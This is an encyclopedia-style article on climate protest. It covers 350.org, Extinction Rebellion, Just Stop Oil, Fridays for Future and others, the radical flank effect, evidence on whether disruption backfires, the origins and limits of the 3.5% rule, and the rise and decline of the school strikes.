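# Climate activism, disruptive protest and the radical flank effect

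## How climate protest is supposed to bring about change

Climate activism is organised pressure on governments, companies and the public to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Most of it takes conventional forms, such as petitions, lobbying, lawful marches and lawsuits. Since 2018, some campaigners have also walked out of school, sat down on motorways, sought arrest in large numbers and thrown food at the glass over famous paintings. Politicians and commentators often call these tactics counterproductive. Researchers have tested that claim with surveys, experiments and counts of news coverage. They have paid particular attention to the radical flank effect, the influence of radical activists on support for moderate groups with the same cause.

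### The main groups

Six groups cover most of the range of tactics. The oldest is 350.org. *SanDiego350’s work for climate justice continues, despite changes to 350.org’s U.S. staffing* (Disenhouse, 2025) lists 350.org's notable American campaigns as opposing the Keystone XL and Dakota Access oil pipelines and promoting divestment, which means selling, or refusing to hold, a targeted industry's shares and bonds. Fridays for Future grew out of the school strike that the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began alone in August 2018. Extinction Rebellion held its first action outside the British Parliament on 31 October 2018, according to Prospect.

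Two more British groups grew out of Extinction Rebellion. Six Extinction Rebellion members founded Insulate Britain in 2021, according to UKERC's *Insulate Britain*, and Just Stop Oil followed in February 2022. Roger Hallam co-founded all three groups, according to e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism*, a repost of a Guardian article from April 2025. Last Generation, in Germany and Austria, used similar methods. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, treat these later groups as a separate category of small groups that focus on specific policies and depend on high-profile disruption to get into the news.

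| Group | Began | Main tactic | Demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350.org | 2008, United States | Campaigns against pipelines; divestment | An end to fossil fuels | Active with a smaller staff; suspended its US programmes in November 2025 |
| Fridays for Future | August 2018, Sweden | School strikes and mass marches | Policies that hold warming to 1.5°C | Active, with far smaller strikes than in 2019 |
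| Extinction Rebellion | 2018, United Kingdom | Mass arrest and blockades at first; later mostly marches | Honesty about the danger, rapid emission cuts, a citizens' assembly | Active; marched in London in September 2026 |
| Insulate Britain | 2021, United Kingdom | Sitting down on motorways | State-funded insulation of all social housing by 2025; a plan to retrofit all homes by 2030 | No longer campaigning |
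| Just Stop Oil | February 2022, United Kingdom | Blocking oil terminals and roads; stunts at museums and sports events | No new UK licences for oil, gas and coal | Ended its protests in April 2025 |
| Last Generation | 2021, Germany and Austria | Road blockades by people who glued themselves down | Government action on its constitutional duty to protect the climate | Dissolved itself in early 2025; two successor groups |

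Three of the six no longer campaign under their own names. The sociologist Graeme Hayes told the Guardian that short life is "in the DNA of these organisations", since constant conflict wears their members out. In The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says we quit*, a writer with 20 years in such movements also says they last a few years at most. Extinction Rebellion survived by moving away from public disruption. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets* (2026) describes its September 2026 march, which followed a giant casserole through London to demand the release of a government security assessment. 350.org ran into financial trouble, with a 25 percent fall in income (Colman, 2025, *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*), but it was still campaigning at the UN climate summit in November 2026 (Quijano, 2026, *No final outcome at COP31*).

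When a group announces that it is ending its protests, the end may also not be final. In February 2026 High Court judge Lambert (2026), in *Valero Energy Limited & Ors v Persons Unknown & Ors*, kept in force an injunction protecting eight oil sites, partly because Just Stop Oil's website promised a new direct action campaign. Legal consequences also outlast the groups. Seven people from Last Generation face trial in Munich on charges of forming a criminal organisation, and Kühn (2026), in *Prozess gegen die Letzte Generation*, expects the case to open in March 2027.

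### Some definitions

Disruptive protest deliberately interrupts ordinary activity, such as traffic, sport or business, without violence against people. Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law, without violence, to press for political change. People who sit down on a motorway do both, but a protest can be one without the other. A slow march with police permission may hold up traffic for an hour without breaking any law, and somebody who openly trespasses on an empty field breaks the law but doesn't disrupt anyone. Members of Just Stop Oil generally acted openly, waiting for the police and giving their names in court. Newer groups such as Shut the System act in secret, so their actions don't meet this definition of civil disobedience.

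A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are noticeably more extreme than those of the rest. A moderate group is an organisation in the same movement that uses conventional tactics, such as lawful marches, petitions or lobbying. Fisher and Renaghan (2023), in *Understanding the growing radical flank of the climate movement*, trace radical flanks to disagreements within a movement over tactics, targets and timetables. Their example is the American civil rights movement, in which activists turned to sit-ins and unpermitted marches after concluding that the courts and legislatures would not give them what they needed.

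Both terms are relative, and a group can move from one category to the other without changing much itself. Extinction Rebellion was the radical flank of British climate politics in 2019. By April 2023, when it held a large and peaceful march in London, Just Stop Oil had replaced it as the radical flank. Radical activists are also not necessarily young. Fisher and Renaghan surveyed 60 American activists from groups that practise civil disobedience and found an average age of 52, though the groups passed on the survey link, so the sample may not be typical.

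### The routes from protest to change

Protesters rarely have the power to make the changes they demand, so they need others to act, such as a minister, a company board or a few million voters. A protest might influence them in several ways.

Small groups depend most on news attention. A stunt produces headlines, which raise the issue's salience, meaning its prominence in news, politics and people's minds. Politicians who would rather have said nothing then have to take a position. Nobody needs to change their mind for this to work. The main weakness is the content of the coverage. Media scholars use the term "protest paradigm" for journalists' routine practice of treating protest as disorder, quoting mainly officials and annoyed bystanders, and putting the protesters' demand near the end of the story. The tactics that win the most attention also tend to reduce public support for the protesters,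 a trade-off known as the activist's dilemma.

Protest may instead work through public opinion. People learn about the problem, or can no longer avoid thinking about it, and governments respond. The sociologist Paul Burstein argued that movements influence policy only in this way. Marco Giugni's analysis of the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements between 1977 and 1995 suggests that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion and political allies already leaned the same way. Berglund and colleagues, who review both works, add that causation can also run the other way, because a worried public produces larger movements.

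Persuasion depends partly on who seems to be protesting. Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist, proposed that movements gain influence when they display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A march of 100,000 people displays numbers. Three people who go to prison for gluing themselves to a road display commitment, but opponents can easily present them as a fringe. Extinction Rebellion set out to have both numbers and commitment. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *About*, it aims to mobilise 3.5% of the population.

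Public opinion puts the most pressure on a government when it affects how people vote. A protest might win supporters for a green party or persuade sympathisers to vote, and rival parties might then adopt the protesters' policy to win those voters back. Opponents can also use protests to win votes. In 2023 Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", hoping that people who disliked the protesters would also come to dislike a party that shared their position on oil licences.

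A blockade can also harm an opponent directly, until conceding does less damage than resisting. Just Stop Oil's early actions followed this logic. In the first week of April 2022 its supporters and others obstructed the Kingsbury oil terminal in Warwickshire, and the police arrested about 48 people. The oil companies responded with injunctions. By September 2023 the group was saying on Twitter that these had made protest at refineries and depots impossible, and that it had "no other choice" but to disrupt the roads. Blocking a road mainly disrupts drivers, who have no power to grant the demand, so a group that does this must again rely on attention.

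Disruptive protest may also lead a government to make concessions to moderates. If it wants the disruption to stop but refuses to reward people who break the law, it may find it convenient to work with a moderate organisation that has a similar proposal. The public may likewise shift its support from protesters blocking a road to a charity with the same goals. The radical flank effect is positive if moderate groups gain support or concessions because of radical protest, and negative if they lose them. Commentators often cite Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X as the classic pair of moderate and radical.

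Finally, an opponent may lose money or legitimacy. Divestment campaigners ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their holdings in fossil-fuel companies. They hope to raise these companies' cost of capital and, perhaps more realistically, to make them less respectable partners for politicians. A state can also lose legitimacy, and Last Generation counted on this. "If they lock us up, there will be an outcry," some of its activists told Lana Henzler, whose interviews with members are the basis of The Ecologist's *After the 'Last Generation'*. There was no outcry, and Henzler concludes that the prosecutions slowed the movement down instead.

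Some of these routes are much better documented than others. In 2025, Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues at Yale reviewed 50 studies of climate activism, and Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, has summarised the results. The reviewers rated the evidence as strong for effects on media coverage and public opinion, and as moderate for effects on votes, politicians' statements and company finances. They found only suggestive evidence for effects on policy and emissions, which activists ultimately want to change. Most of the studies come from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

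### What "counterproductive" can mean

Protest can affect support for the protesters themselves, support for other groups in the movement, support for the policy the protesters demand, and what the government does. Public debate tends to conflate these four outcomes, but they can change independently. For example, a driver stuck behind a blockade may come to loathe the protesters, donate to Friends of the Earth and keep the same view of oil licences, and a year later the government may have passed a harsher protest law. In the survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned in 2023, 16% of the British public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, while 82% agreed that climate change is an important issue.

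To sort out such cases, Berglund and colleagues ask two things about any alleged harm. Did it occur in public opinion or in public policy? And did it fall on the movement's demand or on the movement itself? The answers make a two-by-two table, and for Just Stop Oil its four boxes hold these questions:

| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | Did the group turn the public against Net Zero policies? | Did it turn the public against climate activism? |
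| **Public policy** | Did it damage the UK's Net Zero policy? | Did it increase the repression of protest? |

"Net Zero" here refers to the British target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance whatever remains. A critic who calls throwing soup at a Van Gogh counterproductive could be making any of the four claims, and evidence for one does not establish another. Berglund and colleagues answer no to both questions about the demand, leave open the question about attitudes to activism, and say the group may have contributed somewhat to repression.

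The framework has limits. It has a single box for opinion about the movement, but the radical flank effect requires separating what people think of the radicals from what they think of the moderates, since the first could fall while the second rises. The choice of demand matters as well. Net Zero is a much broader goal than Just Stop Oil's demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. The group chose a narrow demand because its activists wanted a quick win for the wider movement to build on, according to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*. A group can also avoid all four harms without achieving anything. Berglund and colleagues judge that Just Stop Oil's effect on public opinion was neither helpful nor harmful.

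### What the three main kinds of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a protest, then ask them all the same questions about climate policy and compare the answers. Half might read about a lawful march and half about a road blockade. Because chance decided who read what, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the text. This is strong evidence of cause, but the setting is rather artificial. Respondents read one paragraph, once, and answer a minute later. Outside the experiment, many of them would never have seen the story, or would have read it in a hostile newspaper or forgotten it within days. The experiment also cannot include political reactions, such as a minister using the protest to attack the opposition.

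Surveys taken before and after a protest can measure how opinion changes around a real event and its media coverage, but other events in the same weeks can also affect the results. For Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, the polling company YouGov ran three surveys of about 2,000 people each, the first on 29 March 2022, before any significant protest, and the second on 9 April, in the middle of the Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion actions. British support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell between May and July 2023, while Just Stop Oil was constantly in the news. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy independence from Russia are a likelier cause than the protests, since the change came mainly among Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding.

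Protests can also shift opinion by too little for ordinary polls to detect. When opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between two separate samples of that size, the margin is about 3.1 points. The Yale review includes a German study in which concern about climate change rose by about 1.2 points after protests. Two ordinary polls would probably have missed that change. The German researchers used a panel, questioning the same people repeatedly, which removes much of the noise that comes from sampling different people each time. A poll that finds "no significant change" may therefore be consistent with a small gain or a small loss.

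A natural experiment uses chance variation in the world to separate cause from correlation. Suppose that activists plan marches in 200 towns on the same day and that rain keeps people at home in half of them. Where it rains that day is unrelated to the towns' politics, so if the dry towns later vote greener than the wet ones, the larger marches are a plausible reason. The inference holds only if rain affects the vote solely through the marches. This needs some care with climate protests, because the weather may itself affect how much people worry about climate change. The method also measures only the effect of a larger local march compared with a smaller one, not the effect of national news coverage, which reaches wet and dry towns alike. It is therefore better suited to mass movements with many local events than to small protests at a single site, such as the National Gallery.

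None of the three methods works well for government decisions. Britain has one government, which either funds home insulation or does not, and researchers cannot observe what it would have done without the protests. They have to reconstruct the sequence of events and judge whether the protests made a difference. One such judgement, in the Yale review, was that there was a 10% chance that Insulate Britain had brought an insulation policy forward by about a year.

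## Mass arrest as a strategy: Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion's founders concluded from a dataset of uprisings since 1900 that a small percentage of the population could force a government to give way by peacefully breaking the law in the capital. In 2019 the group persuaded thousands of people to block the streets of London, and the police arrested more than a thousand of them in April alone. The group never came near the numbers it thought it needed, and by 2023 it had largely given up the tactic.

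### The plan

The plan came from Rising Up!, a small British activist network that began in 2016 and included Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and Simon Bramwell. Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion* traces the plan to a strategy paper Hallam wrote in December 2017. Campaigners generally believed that frightening people about climate change made them disengage. Hallam thought this might be true of most people, but that 1 to 5 percent would be scared enough to act. He proposed that Rising Up! ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. Bradbrook and some others wanted more preparation first, but the network adopted the idea in 2018 as one of its campaigns.

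Hallam (2019) set out the plan in *Common Sense for the 21st Century*. Thousands of people would gather in the capital, where the government, large companies and the national media are. They would block roads and stay for days or weeks, because a one-day march puts little pressure on a government. They would remain nonviolent, treat the police politely and run the occupation like a festival, so that children and older people could take part. Hallam wanted at least 5,000 to 10,000 people to begin with.

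The authorities then have two bad options. If they tolerate the occupation, the city stays blocked and more people join. If they make mass arrests, the arrests become national news and some of those who hear about them replace the people in custody. Hallam argued that if the police arrest 1,000 people in a day and two million others hear about it, one in 2,000 of them has to turn up to keep the crowd the same size, and that if more come, the crowd grows until the government has to negotiate. The weakness in this argument is its assumption that enough people will come. People who watch a blockade on the news may dislike it, and even sympathisers have to travel, take time off work and risk a criminal record.

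The booklet warns that economic disruption on its own tends to push bystanders towards the authorities if they feel unfairly affected. Hallam's remedy was visible sacrifice, because someone who sits in the road and lets the police carry them away may win sympathy, or at least grudging respect. He therefore advised protesters to use only their bodies, without chains or locks. He also saw an opportunity in the courts, where defendants could ignore the judge and make a long speech about the climate. This would probably put them in prison for contempt. They could soon rejoin the protests after a short sentence, while a long one would make national news.

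The strategy required some cooperation from the police. Extinction Rebellion met officers before its actions and told them what it planned, and Hallam credited these meetings with keeping the blockade of five London bridges calm in November 2018. But officers who know that protesters want to be arrested can also choose not to arrest them. In March 2019 activists poured red paint, representing their children's blood, on the ground outside Downing Street. The police arrested nobody, and Hallam concluded that the authorities wanted to deny the group publicity.

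Hallam's historical examples included the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, which grew within weeks from about 6,500 people to more than 100,000. Another was the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, where police arrested about 1,000 young people on the first day and 3,000 on the second. He generalised from these examples that one or two weeks of such action makes a regime highly likely to collapse or concede major change. Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, called this claim baseless.

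Hallam also wanted a citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery from the whole population, to take over Parliament's sovereign role and leave Parliament only an advisory one. Extinction Rebellion's official demands were less sweeping. They set a 2025 deadline for net zero and limited the assembly to climate policy. Carvalho and Gardner describe this as a programme for reforming the state, but the evidence behind the strategy came from attempts to overthrow states.

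### Where the 3.5% figure came from

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It includes only campaigns to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or secede. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign also needed at least 1,000 participants and counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

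*Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) explains that Chenoweth found the 3.5% figure after the book's original analysis, while preparing a workshop for activists. Every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded. Chenoweth presented the result in a 2013 TEDx talk, and it became known as the 3.5% rule. Commons Library notes that the percentage refers to people at a campaign's largest single event, such as a mass demonstration, not to everyone who took part over the months or years.

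The rule therefore identifies a level of participation above which the dataset contained no failures. It does not measure how much a larger crowd improves a campaign's chances, and one failure above that level is enough to break it. Chenoweth has since reported, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), that the movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine mentions Brunei as another exception.

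Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb that describes past movements, and warns against treating it as a prescription. Most successful nonviolent movements won with less than 3.5% of the population taking part. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as size, and often develop before it. No one knows whether the pattern will hold once activists deliberately aim for the threshold. In the past, a crowd of that size was usually a sign of much wider public support. A group that assembles the crowd without first building that support may not get the same result.

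Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, made a similar point to members in Sheffield in December 2019. He said the movements that reached 3.5% had done so by trying to appeal to most of their country, and had never aimed for that figure. Matthews, who was also a member of Extinction Rebellion, found no other significant challenge to the rule within the group.

Extinction Rebellion's own publicity was much less careful. Its American website claimed that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5% of the population engages in sustained resistance. Speaker notes for its recruitment talks put the requirement at 1 to 3%, and Bradbrook told an interviewer it was 1 to 3.4%, both below that threshold.

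In Britain, 3.5% of the population is more than two million people. In *XR*, a Peace News feature, Carlyle (2019) agreed that two million people could achieve incredible things if they refused to cooperate with the authorities for nine to 18 months. But Carlyle doubted that a cycle of blocking roads to recruit people to block more roads would ever produce such a movement.

Researchers have also questioned the advantage of nonviolence itself. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main statistical models. In three of them, including the one with the most control variables, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. The dataset probably omits some failed nonviolent campaigns, because failed armed revolts attract more attention. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were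 nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding. This does not mean that violence works better. The missing cases also matter less for the 3.5% figure, since historians would be unlikely to overlook a failed movement that involved that share of the population.

### Why a democracy may respond differently

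Matthews mainly objects that the research concerns a different kind of conflict. The original dataset contains no nonviolent campaign from the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, all countries where Extinction Rebellion was active. In a 2016 radio interview, Chenoweth said that researchers did not yet know whether the same success rates applied to campaigns for reforms such as economic justice or women's rights. Hallam partly acknowledged the gap, saying that the model was now "basically happening in a Western democracy for the first time", but he called anyone who ruled out success illiterate in social science.

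There are good reasons to expect a difference. Under a dictatorship, people hide their opposition, and a huge crowd reveals how widespread it is. Police and soldiers then have to decide whether to keep obeying orders. In Belgrade in 2000, officers ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. If enough of the security forces defect, the ruler falls and the campaign has achieved its aim.

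In Britain, everyone already knows that millions of people oppose the government, and voters can remove it at the next election. Carrying a peaceful protester to a police van rarely tests an officer's loyalty to the state. The government also has more ways to respond. Matthews lists accepting some of the demands, offering movement leaders official positions and using the law to restrict protest. The goal is different too, because a ruler can fall in a day, while cutting emissions takes decades of decisions about heating, transport and farming. Most of those decisions come long after the protests end.

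A turnout of 3.5% of the population means little on its own. New Zealand reached that level on 27 September 2019, when an estimated 170,000 people joined a climate strike, and Greenpeace New Zealand announced that this was "enough to change our world". But the strikers gathered for a day and were not trying to bring down the government. The strike involved neither the prolonged noncooperation nor the defections that accompanied such turnouts in the historical cases.

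Matthews thinks that nonviolence and a broad, diverse membership probably help in democracies too, although the dataset cannot prove it. The research does not support concentrating on mass disruption in the capital at the expense of lobbying, local campaigns or action against fossil-fuel companies.

### From the launch to Canning Town

The campaign spent much of 2018 giving public talks around Britain and at first attracted few people who were not already activists. In October the journalist George Monbiot mentioned the campaign in the Guardian, and the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article. About 1,000 people came to the launch outside Parliament on 31 October, where they declared themselves in rebellion against the government and blocked a road. The police made 15 arrests. Hallam estimated that about 80% of the people who blocked the five bridges in November had never done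 anything like it.

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion tried its mass arrest strategy in full. For about two weeks its supporters occupied places in central London, including Waterloo Bridge and Piccadilly Circus, while groups in at least 34 other countries also protested. Carvalho and Gardner cite a study of 1,032 people arrested in London.

Much of the predicted sequence followed. Berglund and colleagues found that UK print media mentioned the group more than 4,000 times that month. By June 2021 it had grown to 1,165 local groups in 79 countries. Parliament declared a climate emergency within days of the occupation's end, but the government accepted neither net zero by 2025 nor a citizens' assembly with real power. The group had mobilised thousands of people, well under 1% of the two million its theory called for.

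The tactic also limited who would join. About 90% of the arrested people in the study were white. This may partly reflect who volunteered for arrest, since people who expect worse treatment from the police have more reason to avoid being arrested. Critics inside and outside the movement argued that seeking arrest while expressing support for the police excluded many people, especially those from ethnic minorities. This was a serious problem because the group needed to attract a cross-section of the country.

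A second round of protests in October 2019 drew larger crowds and led to more than 1,700 arrests in London. It is mostly remembered for the morning rush hour of 17 October, when activists climbed on top of an Underground train at Canning Town, in a working-class part of east London. Furious commuters dragged a protester off the roof. Many members had opposed the plan beforehand, and MEL Magazine reported that Extinction Rebellion's leaders apologised for the disruption. The action was hard to defend because it stopped people from using low-carbon transport to get to work.

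The group's structure made such an action difficult to prevent. Extinction Rebellion let small teams, usually of eight to 12 people, plan their own protests as long as they accepted its principles. Decisions within the movement required only agreement that an idea was "safe enough to try". This allowed the group to hold many protests at once, but it also meant that a handful of people could damage everyone else's reputation.

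*The Flawed Social Science Behind Extinction Rebellion's Change Strategy*, published by Resilience two weeks after Canning Town, argued that the October protests had achieved less than the earlier ones and that the strategy might be reaching its peak. Nafeez Ahmed, who wrote it, was a supporter of the group. The pandemic soon made the question harder to settle. The strategy relied on bringing thousands of people into city streets, which was impractical during lockdowns, and both media coverage and the formation of new local groups slowed.

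### "We Quit" and The Big One

By the time gatherings became possible again, some of the most committed activists had moved on to Insulate Britain and then Just Stop Oil, which relied on frequent disruption by small teams. Hallam, a co-founder of both groups, had reversed his position. His 2019 booklet had described radical change as "primarily a numbers game" and argued that small, high-risk actions had achieved little or nothing.

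On 31 December 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK published *WE QUIT*, a statement announcing a temporary shift away from public disruption as its main tactic. The group credited disruption with raising the alarm, but said that emissions were rising and very little had changed. According to Energy Voice, it also argued that building bridges was a radical act when the state was criminalising protest. It would now prioritise "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". CNN (2023) reported that the group hoped to attract people whom its earlier tactics had alienated. The Canary reported that the spokeswoman Marijn van de Geer agreed when a television interviewer suggested that those tactics had alienated the public.

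Extinction Rebellion first tested its move away from mass arrest with The Big One, a demonstration that began outside Parliament on 21 April 2023. The group had called for 100,000 people to attend. According to The New York Review of Books, the organisers still placed the event in the tradition of the protests that preceded Ukraine's Orange Revolution and the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Berglund and colleagues estimate that the turnout was 100 to 1,000 times that of Just Stop Oil's largest protest. The protest briefly increased press coverage, but Just Stop Oil's much smaller disruptive actions overshadowed it that month. Giving up disruption probably reduced the attention Extinction Rebellion received, but it cannot explain the whole decline, which began with the pandemic and continued from 2021, well before the change of tactics.

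The move did not bring lasting growth in membership either. The number of local groups in the UK fell from 420 in June 2021 to 230 in May 2024, although organisers may have removed some inactive groups from the list. In 2026, almost four years into the "temporary" shift, the group still mostly marches. Hallam has returned to the question of numbers. Planet Critical's *Who Will Lead the Future?*, an interview recorded after his release from prison, discusses a move from civil disobedience campaigns to building a mass movement.

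## Mass participation: Fridays for Future and the school strikes

Fridays for Future drew far larger crowds than Extinction Rebellion and asked much less of participants, who did not have to sit in a road or risk prison. More than 1.6 million people around the world joined its protests in March 2019, less than seven months after Greta Thunberg began striking alone. A reported 7.6 million took part during one week that September.

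### From one striker to a movement

Thunberg, who was 15, sat down outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, about three weeks before a general election. She missed school every day until the vote, and after that only on Fridays. *Protest for a future*, by Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, describes a slow start. The strikes spread to cities such as Gothenburg and Malmö, and on 2 November people joined in at 19 places across Sweden, but Stockholm's weekly strike never attracted more than a couple of hundred people before March 2019.

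Any pupil could copy the school strike without money or training, using only a cardboard sign and a public building to sit in front of. Even a pupil protesting alone made a point that a lone adult would not, because everyone knew the pupil should have been in school. The weekly schedule removed much of the organising, since newcomers in other countries already knew when to turn up. It also let a group of ten feel part of something larger. Organisers then added large coordinated strikes, including four in 2019.

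In Australia the strikes began in October 2018 in Castlemaine, a small city in Victoria. *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba and colleagues) reports that a group of mostly Year 8 pupils, aged about 13 or 14, organised eight strikes by word of mouth, with 20 to 50 people at each. The movement in Australia was not entirely spontaneous, because the Australian Youth Climate Coalition, an established organisation with more than 150,000 members, then helped the pupils build a website and ran workshops on organising strikes. Less than a year later, 50,000 to 60,000 people marched in Sydney.

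National chapters ran themselves, and some didn't use the name Fridays for Future, but they had Thunberg in common. Of the school students surveyed in March 2019, 45% said she had affected their decision to strike "quite" or "very much". The figure was lower in Brussels, where the Belgian movement, Youth for Climate, had well-known leaders of its own.

About a third of the school students named social media as their main source of information about the strikes. More than half had heard about the strike directly from people they knew, usually friends and schoolmates, and almost three-quarters had asked somebody else to come. Schools suit this kind of recruitment because hundreds of people of the same age see each other every day. In Stockholm, the organisers had planned only a stationary rally for 15 March, but in the preceding days one school class after another announced that it would walk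 there, so the event began with a march. One of the main organisers had hoped for just over 1,000 people, and 3,000 to 5,000 came.

### Counting the crowds

The figure of 7.6 million participants for September 2019 combines reports from more than 6,000 events in 185 countries. Researchers could check only a handful of these reports. The total covers a week, so someone who marched on both 20 and 27 September may have been counted twice.

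The two survey teams published crowd estimates for the demonstrations they attended. Seven cities appear in both sets:

| City | 15 March 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
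| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |

The highest estimate for Berlin is nearly three times the lowest, and it matches the figure that the German science news service idw attributes to "organizers and others". In Helsinki the highest estimate was more than three times the lowest. The growth from March to September is much more certain than the totals, because in every city except Brussels the lowest September estimate exceeds the highest one for March.

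National figures for Germany have the same problem. Clean Energy Wire's *“Fridays for Future” strikes have expanded far beyond just students* gives estimates of 300,000 participants in March and 1.4 million in September, while idw says only that the September protests drew more than a million.

### Who came and why

In March the researchers surveyed strikers in 13 European cities and received 1,905 responses. In September they surveyed strikers in 19 cities on several continents and received 3,154. At each demonstration, one team member chose whom to approach, for example by counting rows of marchers, and another handed that person a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire. This prevented interviewers from choosing people who looked friendly, but most people who received a flyer never filled in the questionnaire.

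Teenagers were less likely than others to complete the questionnaire. In Stockholm in March, 54% of questionnaire respondents were under 20, compared with 76% of those interviewed briefly on the spot. The researchers also left out younger children for ethical reasons, so the crowds were probably younger than the published figures suggest.

Even with this bias, the March strikers were young, with a median age of 21. Surveys at climate protests in three European cities in 2009 had found medians between 32 and 48. About two-thirds of the school students were female, which is unusual for a street protest. Seventy-one percent of the strikers had at least one parent with a university degree. The strikes brought new people into the climate movement, but largely from the social groups that already protested most.

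About 38% of the school students had never demonstrated before. First-timers usually make up about 10% of demonstrators, although a 15-year-old has had few chances to attend a demonstration. Only about one in ten of the students belonged to an environmental organisation or gave money to one, compared with 35% of the adults. Established groups probably could not have reached most of these students through their membership lists.

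Some 91% of the strikers hoped to put pressure on politicians, but only about one in ten thought that governments could be relied on to solve environmental problems. About half had doubts about whether the demonstration would make politicians keep their promises on global warming. The strikers were also less united on solutions than their slogans implied. Although they were marching to demand new policies, 59% of the school students agreed that stopping climate change depends mainly on voluntary changes in individual lifestyles.

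These surveys cannot explain why other young people stayed away. *To strike or not to strike* (Cologna, Hoogendoorn and Brick) surveyed 638 Swiss university students, including some who had not joined the strikes. Participation was associated with trust in climate scientists, distrust of governments, enjoyment of protest and a belief that the strikes were succeeding. Some of these attitudes may result from taking part, since going to a good march may lead people to enjoy protest and believe in it.

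In September the organisers invited adults to join, and many did. The median age rose to 28, and the share of 14- to 19-year-olds fell from 45% to 31%. Part of this change could reflect the different selection of cities, but the teenage share also fell in every country surveyed both times except Italy. Women remained a majority, at 59%. Thunberg's influence on young people's decision to strike had weakened everywhere except Sweden, probably because the strikes were by then well known and had local leaders. Hope that policy could deal with climate change had also declined modestly in most of the seven cities, and de Moor and colleagues warned that this might make it harder to keep people coming.

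### A moderate form of disobedience

Where school attendance is compulsory, a school strike is a form of civil disobedience, but researchers usually treat Fridays for Future as the moderate part of the climate movement. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) does so because the German chapter mostly held demonstrations that it had announced in advance and the authorities had approved. The rule-breaking also inconvenienced other people very little, since striking pupils miss their own lessons, whereas a road blockade makes strangers late for work.

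The demands were moderate in form too. Thunberg mostly told politicians to listen to scientists and act accordingly, and argued that children should not have to work out the solutions. This made the movement hard to dismiss as partisan. But as one critic pointed out in 2019, science cannot settle moral and political questions such as who should pay for cutting emissions.

The German press was mostly sympathetic to Fridays for Future. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to rate coverage in eight news outlets, and found that 82% of articles in left-leaning outlets and 65% in right-leaning ones were favourable. Readers' comments were mostly hostile, even in left-leaning outlets, but people who comment on news articles do not represent the public as a whole. According to the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, German journalists usually reported the group's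 demands and goals, so the group largely avoided the protest paradigm. Right-wing populist outlets, however, tended to present all climate protest as criminal.

Politicians disagreed about the strikes. In November 2018 the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for "more learning in schools and less activism". The British prime minister's office complained in February 2019 that the strikes wasted lesson time. In Germany, the leader of the Free Democrats, Christian Lindner, said that climate policy was a matter for professionals, but Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly welcomed the country's strikes.

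Schools were also divided. Some threatened pupils with penalties, but New York City's education department excused pupils who had their parents' permission to join the strike on 20 September 2019. In the March survey, 17% of the school students who had received a personal invitation to the strike said a teacher had invited them. Official permission protected pupils and probably increased turnout, but it also removed the disobedience that had made the tactic stand out.

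Governments could easily praise the movement without committing to anything. Parliaments and international summits invited Thunberg to speak, and in her speech at the United Nations in September 2019 she accused world leaders of failing her generation. Germany's governing parties did agree on a package of climate measures on the day of the September strike, but the movement immediately rejected it as too weak.

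### The decline after 2020

The pandemic exposed the movement's greatest weakness, its reliance on schools. When schools closed in March 2020, pupils could no longer strike by skipping class, and they no longer saw the schoolmates who might have brought them along. Thunberg asked activists to avoid large gatherings and protest online. In Berlin that April, campaigners laid thousands of placards on the grass in front of the parliament building in place of a crowd. A school movement also has to replace its members constantly. Many of the pupils who had organised the 2019 strikes had left school by the time large protests were practical again, and younger ones had never joined the weekly strikes.

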